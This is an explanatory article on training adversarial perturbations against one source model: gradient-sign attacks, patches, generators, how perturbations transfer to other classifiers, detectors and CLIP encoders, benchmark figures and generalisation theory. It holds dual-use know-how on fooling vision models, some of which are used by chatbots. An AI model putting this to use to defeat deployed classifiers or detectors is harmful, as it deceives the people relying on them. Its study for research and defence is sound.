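# Training an adversarial perturbation against a single model: transfer to other models, stability of training, and remedies

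## What it means to train a perturbation against one model

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. In the standard case, someone slightly shifts the value of each pixel in a photograph. A person still sees the same photograph, but an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives a wrong label. Random noise seldom has this effect. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that models misclassify perturbed images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger than the perturbation. Perturbations are more effective because an optimiser finds them by following a model's gradients.

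Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, but people also use perturbations for protection. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Braun, Grebe et al., 2026) alters the pictures in exam questions so that AI assistants tend to pick a particular wrong answer, which helps expose students who copy from them. Attackers and protectors often have no access to the internals of the model that will read the input, so they train the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. A common claim is that a perturbation trained on only one model overfits to that model, works badly on others and is unstable to train.

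### Budget, transfer and success rate

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss (the measure of error) on fixed data. The adjustments are based on the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. Training a perturbation keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, using the gradient with respect to the pixels.

Computing that gradient requires a copy of the model, including its weights. The model that supplies the gradient is called the source model, or in many papers the "surrogate". An unseen model is one used to test the perturbation but not to train it, and transfer is the perturbation's success on unseen models. Transfer has been known since at least 2014, when *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy) discussed why an input made for one network often fools another with a different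 architecture or different training data.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an image may change, usually by capping the change to any single pixel. Without a cap the task would be trivial, since one could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Pixel values commonly run from 0 to 255, and Kurakin and his co-authors kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still uses 16 in its benchmark.

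Two definitions of the success rate are in use. Wang and colleagues define it as the share of all perturbed inputs that the tested model labels wrongly. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the share of inputs fooling the source model that also fool the tested model. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 perturbed images fool the source model, and that 400 of those 800 and 50 of the others fool the tested model. The success rate is then 45% under the first definition and 50% under the second. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, which is harder.

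### The gradient-sign updates

Let f be the source model, x the input, y its correct label, L the loss and δ the perturbation. The problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

For small changes the loss is nearly linear in the pixels, so each pixel adds its own gradient times its own change. The best choice under the cap follows at once: move every pixel by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This is the one-step update of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method:

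δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Consider a two-pixel example with made-up linear models, each of which computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and classifies the image as a cat when the score is positive. The perturbation δ is trained against model A, the source model, without using models B and C. The image is a cat with pixel values (0.6, 0.4), and each pixel can change by at most 0.1. Model A has weights (3, −2) and b = −0.8, so its score is 0.2 and it classifies the image correctly. The gradient of the usual logistic loss with respect to the pixels is about (−1.35, +0.90). Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign gives δ = (−0.1, +0.1) and a new image of (0.5, 0.5). Model A's score falls to −0.3, so it misclassifies the new image.

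| Model | Weights | b | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | (3, −2) | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| B (unseen) | (2, −1) | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| C (unseen) | (2, +1) | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The perturbation transfers to B, whose weights have the same signs as A's. It fails on C, where darkening the first pixel lowers the score by 0.2 but brightening the second raises it by 0.1. The change (−0.1, −0.1) would have fooled C within the same budget.

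The method is powerful on real images because they have many more pixels. If n pixels each move by ε and the average size of a weight is m, a linear score shifts by εmn. On a 28-by-28 image, moving every pixel by only 0.01 against weights of average size 0.5 shifts the score by almost 4. For a linear model, the one-step update is optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε at a quarter of the pixel range, the error rose to 99%.

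Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the starting image can mislead further out. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the step with a small step size α, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result back into the budget:

δ₍ₜ₊₁₎ = clip to ±ε of [δ₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x + δ₍ₜ₎), y))].

Experiments with the iterated update used steps of one pixel value and, for a budget of 16, twenty repetitions. On model A, iterating gives the same perturbation as a single step, because a linear model has the same gradient signs everywhere. Suppose instead that the source model were curved, so that brightening the second pixel helped the attack up to about +0.04 and hurt it beyond that. The one-step update would still push this pixel to +0.1. With α = 0.05, the iterated update first moves to (−0.05, +0.05). The gradient sign at the second pixel is reversed there, so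 the next step leads to (−0.1, 0), and the second pixel then stays near its best value. The iterated update therefore follows the source model more closely, including its curvature.

### What people train, and against what kind of model

The simplest kind of perturbation is made for a single input, so a new one has to be trained for every image. Braun and colleagues make theirs this way, one for each exam picture.

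A universal perturbation is a single change that works on most inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the classifier on an image, they computed the smallest extra change that would, added it, and projected the sum back within the size limit. They stopped once the share of fooled images passed a chosen threshold.

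Printed patches do not need to be invisible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replaced a small area of the picture and let the pixels inside it take any value, so the practical limit is the patch's size. They trained the patch over many images, positions, rotations and scales at once so that it would still work when stuck on a real table. In their demonstration, a network classified a banana correctly with 97% confidence, but classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker was placed beside the banana. They trained some patches against a single classifier and others against five together.

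The fourth product is a network that generates perturbations. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) fed an image to a generator, scaled its output to the perturbation budget, added it to the image and passed the sum to a frozen classifier. They trained the generator by backpropagating through the classifier to update the generator's weights. After training, the generator could produce a perturbation for a new image within milliseconds, without the classifier. The same set-up yields a universal perturbation if the generator receives one fixed random pattern as input instead of images.

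Universal perturbations, patches and generators have to work on new inputs as well as new models, and they can fail at either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they carried over, to some extent, to both. A patch that is said to "overfit" may be overfitted to the training images or to the source model, so it helps to check which is meant.

The loss depends on the kind of source model. For a classifier, each input has a correct label, and the perturbation is trained to lower that label's probability. An encoder has no labels. It turns an image, voice or text into a vector of numbers that other systems use, and the perturbation is trained to push the altered input's vector away from the original's. *ClearMask* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method for the encoders inside voice-cloning systems. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang,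 Erfani and colleagues, 2025) trains one universal perturbation in much the same way against CLIP, a family of encoders that place images and captions in a common space and that many chatbots use to process images. A targeted version instead pulls the altered image's vector towards the vector of a chosen text.

"Detector" has two meanings. An object detector finds and labels things in a scene. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) places a patch on each detected object and trains the patch to lower the detector's confidence that anything is there. The other kind of detector is a two-class classifier that decides whether a picture is a real photograph or the output of a generator. *RAID* (2025) is a benchmark of images perturbed against seven of these classifiers together, so that the perturbations also work on detectors outside the set.

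### The claim as five premises

The claim about single-model training packs several statements into one. Taken apart, it runs as follows.

1. Training fits a perturbation to the model whose gradients it follows.
2. Part of what the perturbation fits is peculiar to that model.
3. That part uses up budget and does nothing on other models.
4. The same dependence on one model makes the training unstable.
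5. Adding source models cures both the poor transfer and the instability.

The first premise comes close to describing the procedure, since the formula includes no other model. The other premises could each be false even if the first is true. Two networks might have so much in common that little of the perturbation is specific to either. And a change that suits one model better than another isn't necessarily wasted on every unseen model. In the two-pixel example, brightening the second pixel helps on A and B, but on C it works against the first pixel. How much of the budget is wasted therefore depends on the unseen model.

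The fourth premise, about instability, is separate from the first three. Poor transfer is a gap in the perturbation's performance between models, measured after training. Instability would appear during training on the source model, as updates that swing back and forth, a loss that stalls, or runs that end in very different places. A perturbation could train smoothly and still fail on every other model. The fifth premise is that training against more models fixes both problems, but it might fix only one.

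### How the literature words it

Researchers often say that training against a single model limits transfer, though with varying confidence. In the CLIP study, Huang and colleagues write that "relying on a single surrogate model" may limit transferability, and they name architecture, training objective and pre-training data as factors that influence how well a perturbation carries over. Their sentence concerns only transfer, not the stability of training. In the voice study, Wang and colleagues state without hedging that transfer is limited "due to overfitting" when the gradient comes from a single encoder. For object detectors, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, observe that people usually optimise a patch on one specific network with one specific dataset, so transfer cannot be taken for granted. *RAPID*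 (2026), on protecting image-generation services from copying, makes the narrower claim that transfer from a single source model is limited when the other model belongs to a distant family of encoders.

Papers differ on why a perturbation trained against one model transfers poorly to others. According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), one-step and iterated methods "often overfit the surrogate model". *The Power of Many* (2025) describes ordinary attacks as coupling the perturbation to one fixed set of weights. It instead trains a generator against a newly randomised classifier on each pass through the data, so that the generator cannot overfit to a single model. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) separates shared gradients from "surrogate-specific"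 ones and attributes poor transfer partly to "ineffective gradient updates". *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) starts from the same maximisation on one source model, but traces the limited generalisation to the form of the optimisation problem rather than to the number of models.

Papers report unstable training much less often than poor transfer, and they tend to attribute it to something other than the use of a single model. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, found vanishing gradients when they trained universal perturbations on small batches of images and poor local optima when they used large ones. In the patch study, Huang and colleagues traced a stall to a schedule that cut the learning rate drastically when the loss stayed flat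 for a while. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) attributes convergence on local minima to ensembles whose source models are too similar.

Words like "stabilise" occur in work on single source models. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues describe momentum (carrying over part of the previous steps' direction) as a way to stabilise the updates. This implies that updates without momentum wander, but not that a second model would steady them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) links a training failure to a method of making perturbations, but it concerns training a model on perturbed images rather than training a perturbation.

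*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) comes closest to the full claim. It says that attacking several models together helps to "find better local maxima" and makes it easier to generalise to other models. That covers both cures in the fifth premise, if a better maximum counts as stability. But the paper also measured the update directions from different models on the same image and found almost no agreement, so adding models creates a difficulty that a single source model does not have.

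## How much success is lost on models not used in training

If part of a perturbation works only on its source model, the success rate should fall on other models. Wang and colleagues measured this fall in their 2026 benchmark. Using a budget of 16 (ε = 16/255), they perturbed 1,000 photographs labelled with categories from ImageNet, the dataset used to train most image classifiers. The source model was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. They tested the perturbed images on three other convolutional networks and on four vision transformers, which cut an image into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong label.

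| Model tested | Type | One-step update | Iterated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | convolutional | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| Swin | transformer | 19.4% | 15.7% |
| Visformer | transformer | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| PiT | transformer | 14.1% | 11.7% |
| ViT | transformer | 11.9% | 7.5% |

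With ten steps, the iterated update fooled ResNet-50 on almost every image. On the seven unseen models it averaged just under 20%.

### Why the reversal points to overfitting

The more thorough optimiser doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowered it on all seven other models, from 28.5% to 19.6% on average. Overfitting in ordinary machine learning follows the same pattern, with further training lowering the error on the training data while the error on new data rises. The simplest explanation is that the optimiser's later steps fitted the perturbation to details of ResNet-50's loss that the other models do not share. Low transfer alone would not prove overfitting, because the unseen models might be harder to fool in general, or the optimiser might have stopped before it found a strong perturbation. In either case, though, a more thorough optimiser should raise the success rate on every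 model, or at least not lower it.

The size of the perturbation may also play a part. The iterated update can leave some pixels short of the full 16, which makes the perturbation smaller overall, and a smaller perturbation tends to disturb any model less. Those pixels stop short because of ResNet-50's gradients, so this effect also comes from following one model closely. Source-specific details would then leave some of the budget unused, whereas the common claim is that they use it up.

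In the table, the one-step update unexpectedly did better on VGG-16 than on its own source, ResNet-50, probably because ResNet-50 is hard to fool in a single step. Wang and colleagues note that the current public weights for ResNet models come from training with stronger data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and are more robust than the older weights. Earlier results in *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark's code library, used the smaller ResNet-18 as the source. The one-step update fooled that source on 96.1% of images and a DenseNet, another convolutional network, on 60.2%. The iterated update reached 100% on the source but only 42.9% on the DenseNet. The one-step update's advantage on other models therefore appears with both sources, but its weak result on the source appears only with ResNet-50.

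Newer methods fool VGG-16 on more than 90% of images with ResNet-50 as their only source model, so neither update achieves the best transfer possible from a single source.

### Similar models and chosen labels

The iterated update succeeded on 29% of images on average for the unseen convolutional networks and on 12% for the transformers. The source, ResNet-50, is itself convolutional, so the loss seems to grow as the tested model becomes less like the source, though transformers might also be harder to fool in general. When Wang and colleagues used a transformer, ViT, as the source, with a method designed for transformers, success averaged about 69% both on the four convolutional networks and on the three other transformers. The transformers were no longer harder to fool, so similarity to the source does matter. But VGG-16 was again the easiest unseen model to fool, at 80%, so its high place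 in the table is partly due to its own weakness.

How a model was trained can matter as much as its architecture. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran the same attacks from two source models with the same architecture. One had ordinary training and the other adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images so that the model resists them. One attack, which randomly varies the source's internal connections, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 49% of images when run from the ordinary source and 18% when run from the adversarially trained one. Against a highly robust transformer, the adversarially trained source did better, with 8.2% compared with 0.5% for the ordinary source. Because the better source changed with the target, success depends on the match between the two models and not only on how strong the source is or how robust the target is.

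Transfer drops further when the perturbation has to produce one chosen label. One method in the benchmark shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient. Its untargeted version made VGG-16 misclassify 96.8% of images, but its targeted version produced the chosen label on only 27.2%. On ViT the figures were 54.3% and 4.4%. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so the unseen model can be wrong in 999 ways, only one of which is the chosen label. Weak optimisation on the source model cannot explain the drop, because the targeted version ran for 300 steps instead of ten and succeeded on every image there.

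This drop varies a lot between methods. Success fell from 95.1% to 80.5% on VGG-16 for another method, which learns what combination of image transformations to apply at each step.

### Errors that the perturbation did not cause

The benchmark's success rates also count images that the model would have mislabeled without any perturbation. This matters most for an adversarially trained model that Wang and colleagues tested. It mislabeled 40.0% of images after the one-step update and 39.7% after the iterated one, and most other attacks produced only slightly higher error rates. Taken at face value, these rates would mean that the iterated update transferred better to a model trained to resist perturbations than to VGG-16.

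Most of that 40% is probably error the model would make without any perturbation. The model, from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), was trained adversarially, which usually somewhat lowers accuracy on normal images. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) tested a ResNet-50 trained with the same method on unperturbed ImageNet pictures. Its error was 32% when the training perturbations had a budget of 2, 36% with a budget of 4 and 46% with a budget of 8. The photographs differ from those in the benchmark, so one cannot simply subtract these error rates from the 40%, but 40% is well within their range.

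The targeted results also suggest that the adversarially trained model's errors are mostly ordinary ones. Under the block-shuffling method, the model misclassified 44.8% of images but gave the attacker's chosen label for 0.0%. In the earlier *TransferAttack* results, which used different photographs, the adversarially trained model misclassified about 30% under most attacks. The error rate varied with the photographs but hardly with the attack, as would be expected if the model made these errors without the attack.

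The remedy is to report how each model performs without a perturbation. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) does this for a large set of models on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. The table gives error rates averaged over nine attacks. A "defended" model is built to resist perturbations, and the defended source here is the one with middling robustness.

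| Models tested | No perturbation | From undefended sources | From a defended source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| 17 defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Let e be the ordinary error rate and r the error rate on perturbed images. If the perturbation rarely corrects a mistake, the share of right answers that it destroys is about

(r − e) / (1 − e).

With undefended sources, this is 44% for the undefended models and about 2% for the defended ones. The raw error rates, 57% and 30%, greatly understate the difference between the two groups.

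Each model's ordinary errors are included in both columns, so the comparison between the one-step and iterated updates still holds, including the 18-point difference on VGG-16. But they make the lowest figures hard to interpret. Some of ViT's 7.5% may be mistakes it would have made without the perturbation, in which case the transfer to ViT was even lower than 7.5%.

### Weak targets and unequal settings

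Djilani and colleagues criticise the field for testing on models that are too easy to fool. They reviewed ten explanations of why perturbations transfer and found that the experiments behind five of them included no defended target. Many experiments also allowed large perturbation budgets. In their own tests, they used a budget of 4/255 and counted an image only if the perturbation changed the model's answer, which excludes errors the model makes without the perturbation. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded on 90% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 3% against an adversarially trained one.

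That drop combines two effects, since the adversarially trained model is harder to fool and also differs from the ordinary source. Fenaux and colleagues argue that earlier studies of defended targets underestimated transfer because they used only undefended sources. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, one attack raised the error of defended models by 3.4 percentage points when it used undefended sources and by 17.2 points when it used a defended source. The usual choice of models can therefore overstate transfer when the targets are easy to fool and understate it when an undefended source is used against defended targets.

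Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods transferred worse than an older one when all of them ran under the same settings, which suggests that the papers introducing the newer methods had compared them with weak baselines. Some studies also test perturbed images as unrounded decimal numbers, but image files store whole pixel values, and saving the file can alter a small perturbation. Methods also differ in computing time, because many recent ones average gradients over several altered copies of the image at every step. A method that uses twenty gradients per step may beat one that uses a single gradient, yet do no better when both use the same amount of computation.

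### Patches on object detectors

In an unusually complete test, Lin, Chu and colleagues (*Diffusion to Confusion*, 2023) trained nine patches, each against a different object detector, and tried every patch on all nine detectors. Each patch began as a natural-looking picture from an image generator, and training altered it until the detector tended to miss the person wearing it. They measured mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds people and falls when it raises false alarms. They set each detector's score on unpatched pictures to 100, so a lower score means a more effective patch.

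The patches lowered the score to an average of 21 on the detector used in training and 46 on the other eight. Of the nine patches, the one trained against a given detector always lowered that detector's score the most. This is strong evidence that training fits a patch to the detector it is trained against.

Covering part of a person lowers the score whatever the patch looks like. An untrained starting picture already lowered the average to 66. Training removed a further 45 points on the source detector and 20 on the others, so a little under half of its effect transferred. Measuring from 100 instead of 66 would raise that share to about two-thirds, but it would count damage that any patch would do as an effect of training.

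However, a patch does not always work best on the model it was trained against, because detectors, like classifiers, differ in how well they resist attack. The patch trained against the detector Faster R-CNN left that detector with a score of 38 but lowered the score of YOLOv2, which was not used in training, to 30.

Bayer and colleagues extended the test to 28 newer real-time detectors and trained ten patches against each. Within a family of detectors, larger source models usually gave patches that transferred better. Patches trained against most other families were more effective against YOLO-NAS detectors than patches trained against YOLO-NAS itself. Training against YOLO-NAS seems to have produced weak patches. Overfitting cannot explain the result, because an overfitted patch should still do well on its source. Poor transfer can therefore come from failing to find a strong patch, as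 well as from fitting the source too closely.

In the controls run by Bayer and colleagues, the effect of random-noise patches depended heavily on the test pictures. It was negligible on a set of pedestrian photographs but much larger on COCO, a more varied collection. Plain mid-grey patches affected every detector. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training, where the same grey often fills the gaps around images.

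### Perturbation generators

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, ran an early comparison of training against one classifier and training against several. They trained five generators that turn random numbers into universal perturbations, one against each of four classifiers and the fifth against all four together. They then tested all five on three other classifiers, CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and counted an image as fooled if its predicted label changed.

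| Source | Average success on the three held-out classifiers |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 60.2% |
| VGG-16 | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.9% |
| All four | 76.4% |

The four generators trained against a single model had success rates between 78% and 94% on that model. Their success rates were lower on classifiers not used in training, and training against all four source models recovered part of the loss.

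The size of the gain is uncertain. Mopuri and colleagues report an average of 71% for the VGG-16 generator on the three held-out classifiers, but the separate results they give elsewhere in the paper for each classifier average 64%. For the other three generators, the two averages agree to within three points. If 64% is right, the four sources together beat the best single source by 12 points instead of 5.

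Some of the loss came from causes other than the number of source models. With ResNet-152 as the only source, raising the number of training images from 1,000 to 50,000 lifted success on the source from 62% to 91%, and on three unseen classifiers from 39% to 67%. A generator trained on too few images does badly on every classifier, including the source, so its results on unseen classifiers alone could be mistaken for overfitting to the source. The generator trained against VGG-16 was also weaker than it could have been, since the one trained against VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 more often (81% compared with 78%).

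Each held-out classifier also had a close relative among the four used in training. CaffeNet resembles VGG-F, VGG-19 is a deeper version of VGG-16, and ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. The generators trained only on VGG-F, VGG-16 or ResNet-50 each transferred best to that classifier's relative, with success rates of 81%, 73% and 66%. Training only on the closest relative of each held-out classifier would therefore have given an average of 74%, against 76.4% for the generator trained on all four. Most of the advantage of using several sources in this experiment could have come from including a close relative of every held-out classifier.

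## Transfer as generalisation: models in the role of training data

The fall in success on unseen models looks like overfitting, and some researchers take that comparison literally. Here the perturbation is what is trained, and models take the place of the training and test examples.

| Ordinary training | Training a perturbation |
|---|---|
| Weights of the model | Pixel changes δ |
| Training examples | Source models |
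| Test examples | Unseen models |
| Limits on the weights | Perturbation budget |
| Accuracy on new examples | Transfer |

On this view, training against a single source model is like fitting a model to one example. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the analogy to 2018 and builds a theory of transfer on it. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to argue for many more source models, much as developers of language models gather more text. The mathematics is relevant to two premises of the common claim, namely that training fits a perturbation to its source model and that the part specific to that model wastes perturbation budget.

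### Population loss, empirical loss and transferability error

Imagine a very large collection of models that all do the same task. For an image x with correct label y, the population loss of a perturbation δ is its average loss over the whole collection:

Lₚ(δ) = average of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all models f.

The empirical loss is the average over the N source models alone:

Lₑ(δ) = (1/N) · [ℓ(f₁(x + δ), y) + … + ℓ(f_N(x + δ), y)].

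An attacker wants a high population loss but can compute only the empirical loss. Let δ* be the perturbation within the budget that has the highest population loss, and let δ̂ be the one with the highest empirical loss. Yao and colleagues define the transferability error of δ̂ as

TE = Lₚ(δ*) − Lₚ(δ̂).

If the best possible perturbation would raise the average loss to 5 and the one found raises it to 3, the transferability error is 2. The error cannot be negative, because no perturbation can raise the average loss more than the best possible one.

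Transferability error differs from the drop in success between source and unseen models. If no perturbation within the budget fools most models, one trained on a single source may show a large drop but have a small error, because it is still close to the best available. A perturbation that is weak on every model shows no drop, but its error can be large.

### A linear example

Suppose that every model's loss is linear near the image, so that a perturbation raises it by g · δ, where g is the model's gradient. Each gradient is the sum of a part s that all models share and a private part pᵢ:

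gᵢ = s + pᵢ.

The shared part has length 1, each private part has length 3, and all the parts are at right angles to one another. The budget limits the overall length of δ to 1 instead of capping the change to each pixel, which keeps the algebra short. Yao and colleagues also limit the length.

With N source models, the average gradient is

ḡ = s + (p₁ + … + p_N)/N.

By Pythagoras' theorem its squared length is 1 + N · (3/N)² = 1 + 9/N. The perturbation that raises the empirical loss most points along ḡ and has length 1, so δ̂ = ḡ/√(1 + 9/N). Its effect on each source model is

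gᵢ · δ̂ = (1 + 9/N)/√(1 + 9/N) = √(1 + 9/N).

An unseen model's private part is at right angles to everything in ḡ. Only the shared part counts there, and the effect is

1/√(1 + 9/N).

The best possible perturbation points along s and raises every model's loss by 1. In a very large collection of models, the parts specific to each model average out, so a perturbation's transferability error is 1 minus the amount by which it raises an unseen model's loss.

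| Source models | Effect on each source | Effect on an unseen model | Transferability error | Private share of δ̂'s squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 64 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 12% |

Both premises hold in this example. A perturbation trained on one model affects that model ten times as much as any other, and 90% of its squared length is in the private part. Training on more sources improves transfer because the private parts partly cancel in the average, while the shared part stays at full size, but the effect on the sources themselves falls to a third of its original size.

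A cap on each pixel gives similar figures, but the loss arises differently. Each pixel's change is limited separately, so a private gradient does harm only where it outweighs the shared one and flips the sign. Suppose the shared gradient has the same size at every pixel and the private parts add normally distributed random values with a standard deviation three times as large. Training on one model then moves about 63% of the pixels in the right direction for the shared part and 37% in the wrong direction, which leaves 26% of the best possible effect. With 4, 9 and 64 source models, this rises to 50%, 68% and 99%.

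This result depends largely on the private parts being at right angles, which guarantees that a private part has no effect on other models. Suppose instead that the unseen model is closely related to the single source, and that the cosine of the angle between their private parts is 0.5. The effect on the unseen model is then (1 + 9 × 0.5)/3.16 = 1.74, whereas even an unlimited number of unrelated sources would give only 1. If the cosine is −0.2, the effect is (1 − 1.8)/3.16 = −0.25, and the perturbation makes the unseen model slightly more likely to answer correctly. The premise about wasted budget is therefore true for unrelated models, too pessimistic for related models and too optimistic for models that react in opposite ways.

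### Bounding the error

Real networks are not linear, so the theory looks for a limit on the transferability error that holds for any kind of model. Adding and subtracting the empirical losses of δ* and δ̂ splits the error into three brackets:

TE = [Lₚ(δ*) − Lₑ(δ*)] + [Lₑ(δ*) − Lₑ(δ̂)] + [Lₑ(δ̂) − Lₚ(δ̂)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because δ̂ has the highest empirical loss of all allowed perturbations. Each outer bracket compares the two losses of a single perturbation. Neither can exceed G, the largest gap between population and empirical loss over all allowed perturbations. Therefore

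TE ≤ 2G.

Yao and colleagues then take the largest gap over all possible inputs, including those outside the budget. The inequality stays true but becomes looser.

In the linear example, the gap between the two losses is δ times the average private part, which has length 3/√N. The bound is therefore 6/√N, which is 6 for one source model, 2 for nine and 0.75 for 64. The true errors are 0.68, 0.29 and 0.06. A perturbation of length 1 can change the population loss by at most 1 in either direction, so the error can never exceed 2, and the bound is informative only with more than nine source models.

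An attacker cannot compute G, since that would take every model in the collection. The theory replaces it with a quantity called Rademacher complexity, which measures how freely an input can fit a given set of models. Toss a fair coin for each source model, and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the one input that does best at raising the loss on the heads models while keeping it low on the tails models:

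R_N = average over coin tosses of the largest possible (1/N) · [σ₁ℓ(f₁(x), y) + … + σ_Nℓ(f_N(x), y)].

If R_N is large, almost any pattern of fooled and unfooled models can be matched by some input, so fooling the source models is weak evidence that an input will fool other models.

For linear models, the largest value is at most the length of (1/N)(σ₁g₁ + … + σ_Ng_N) times B, the greatest length an input may have. When one squares the length of that sum, the products of different coins average to zero and only the N squared gradient lengths remain. If no gradient is longer than C, this gives

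R_N ≤ BC/√N.

In the linear example, B is 1 and C is √10, so the complexity is at most 3.16/√N. It shrinks as the number of models grows because no single perturbation can fit many independent coin tosses at once.

For deep networks, Yao and colleagues replace C with the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, times a factor that grows slowly with depth. With ten layers whose weight matrices each have size 5, the product is almost ten million, and even for inputs of length 1 the complexity bound stays above 1 until there are more than 10¹⁵ source models.

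The formula also implies that source models with smaller weights should give better transfer. Yao and colleagues tested this by limiting the length of each weight vector and measuring accuracy on perturbed images, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Averaged over six networks, accuracy was 80% at a limit of 5, 78% at 1 and 92% at 0.1. Tightening the limit to 1 strengthened the attack slightly, but tightening it to 0.1 weakened it, probably because very constrained networks are of little use to an attacker. On ImageNet, they retrained three source models to shrink their weights by 1% to 21%. When they used momentum, average success on five unseen models rose only from 60.1% to 61.9%.

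### What the theory says about one source

The complete bound in Yao and colleagues' paper adds a term for bad luck in the choice of source models. If the models are independent, the bound is

TE ≤ 4R_N + √((36β²/N) · ln(4√2/p)),

where β is the largest possible loss and p is the chance that the bound fails. With one source and p = 5%, the bad-luck term alone is about 13β. The transferability error can never exceed β, so the bound says nothing. The term drops below β only at 171 source models, far more than most attacks use. A bound this loose shows which way the error should move as sources are added, but cannot show that one source is too few.

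A 2021 lemma by Yang and colleagues, which Yao and colleagues restate, limits how often a source model and a target model disagree on perturbed images. It assumes that each model is wrong on at most a share e of ordinary images. It also assumes that the distributions of ordinary and perturbed images differ by at most ρ in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The two models then disagree on at most a share 2e + ρ of the perturbed images. For any strong attack, this limit is too loose to guarantee good transfer. If the source is wrong on 5% of ordinary images and 99% of perturbed ones, ρ must be at least 0.94, which puts the limit above 100%.

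A more useful result for one source comes from information theory. Yao and colleagues bound the average difference between a perturbation's loss on its sources and its loss on models in general. The bound depends on the mutual information I, which measures how much someone could infer about the source models from the perturbation. For independent models it simplifies to

β · √(I/(2N)).

This can be small even when N is 1. If I is 0.02 nats (like bits, but using natural logarithms), the average difference is at most a tenth of β. A perturbation trained on one model can therefore transfer well if training on another model would have produced much the same perturbation. It must also raise the loss on its source model, since random noise has I = 0 and rarely fools any model.

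The mutual-information bound is consistent with the iterated update's poorer transfer in the benchmark. The iterated update follows its source model more closely than the one-step update does, so the resulting perturbation presumably carries more information about that model. Mutual information is hard to measure for images and networks of this size, so the bound is more useful for explaining this pattern than for predicting any particular success rate.

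### How fast more models should help

Liu and colleagues, in their scaling-law paper, ask how quickly δ̂ approaches δ* as source models are added. They assume that the source models are independent draws from one distribution and that δ̂ does approach δ* eventually. Their theorem then states that

√N · (δ̂ − δ*) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹.

H is the curvature of the population loss at δ*, and C is now the covariance of the models' gradients at that point. As the number of models N grows, the distance between the two perturbations shrinks as 1/√N and the loss gap as 1/N. The paper treats targeted attacks, which minimise a loss, but the same argument applies to maximising one.

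The proof starts from the fact that a smooth loss has zero gradient at an optimum. The population gradient is therefore zero at δ*, while the average gradient of the N source models differs from zero there by a sampling error, which is about 1/√N by the central limit theorem. Dividing this error by the curvature gives the distance between δ* and the optimum for the source models. The loss is flat to first order near an optimum, so it rises in proportion to the square of this distance, which is about 1/N.

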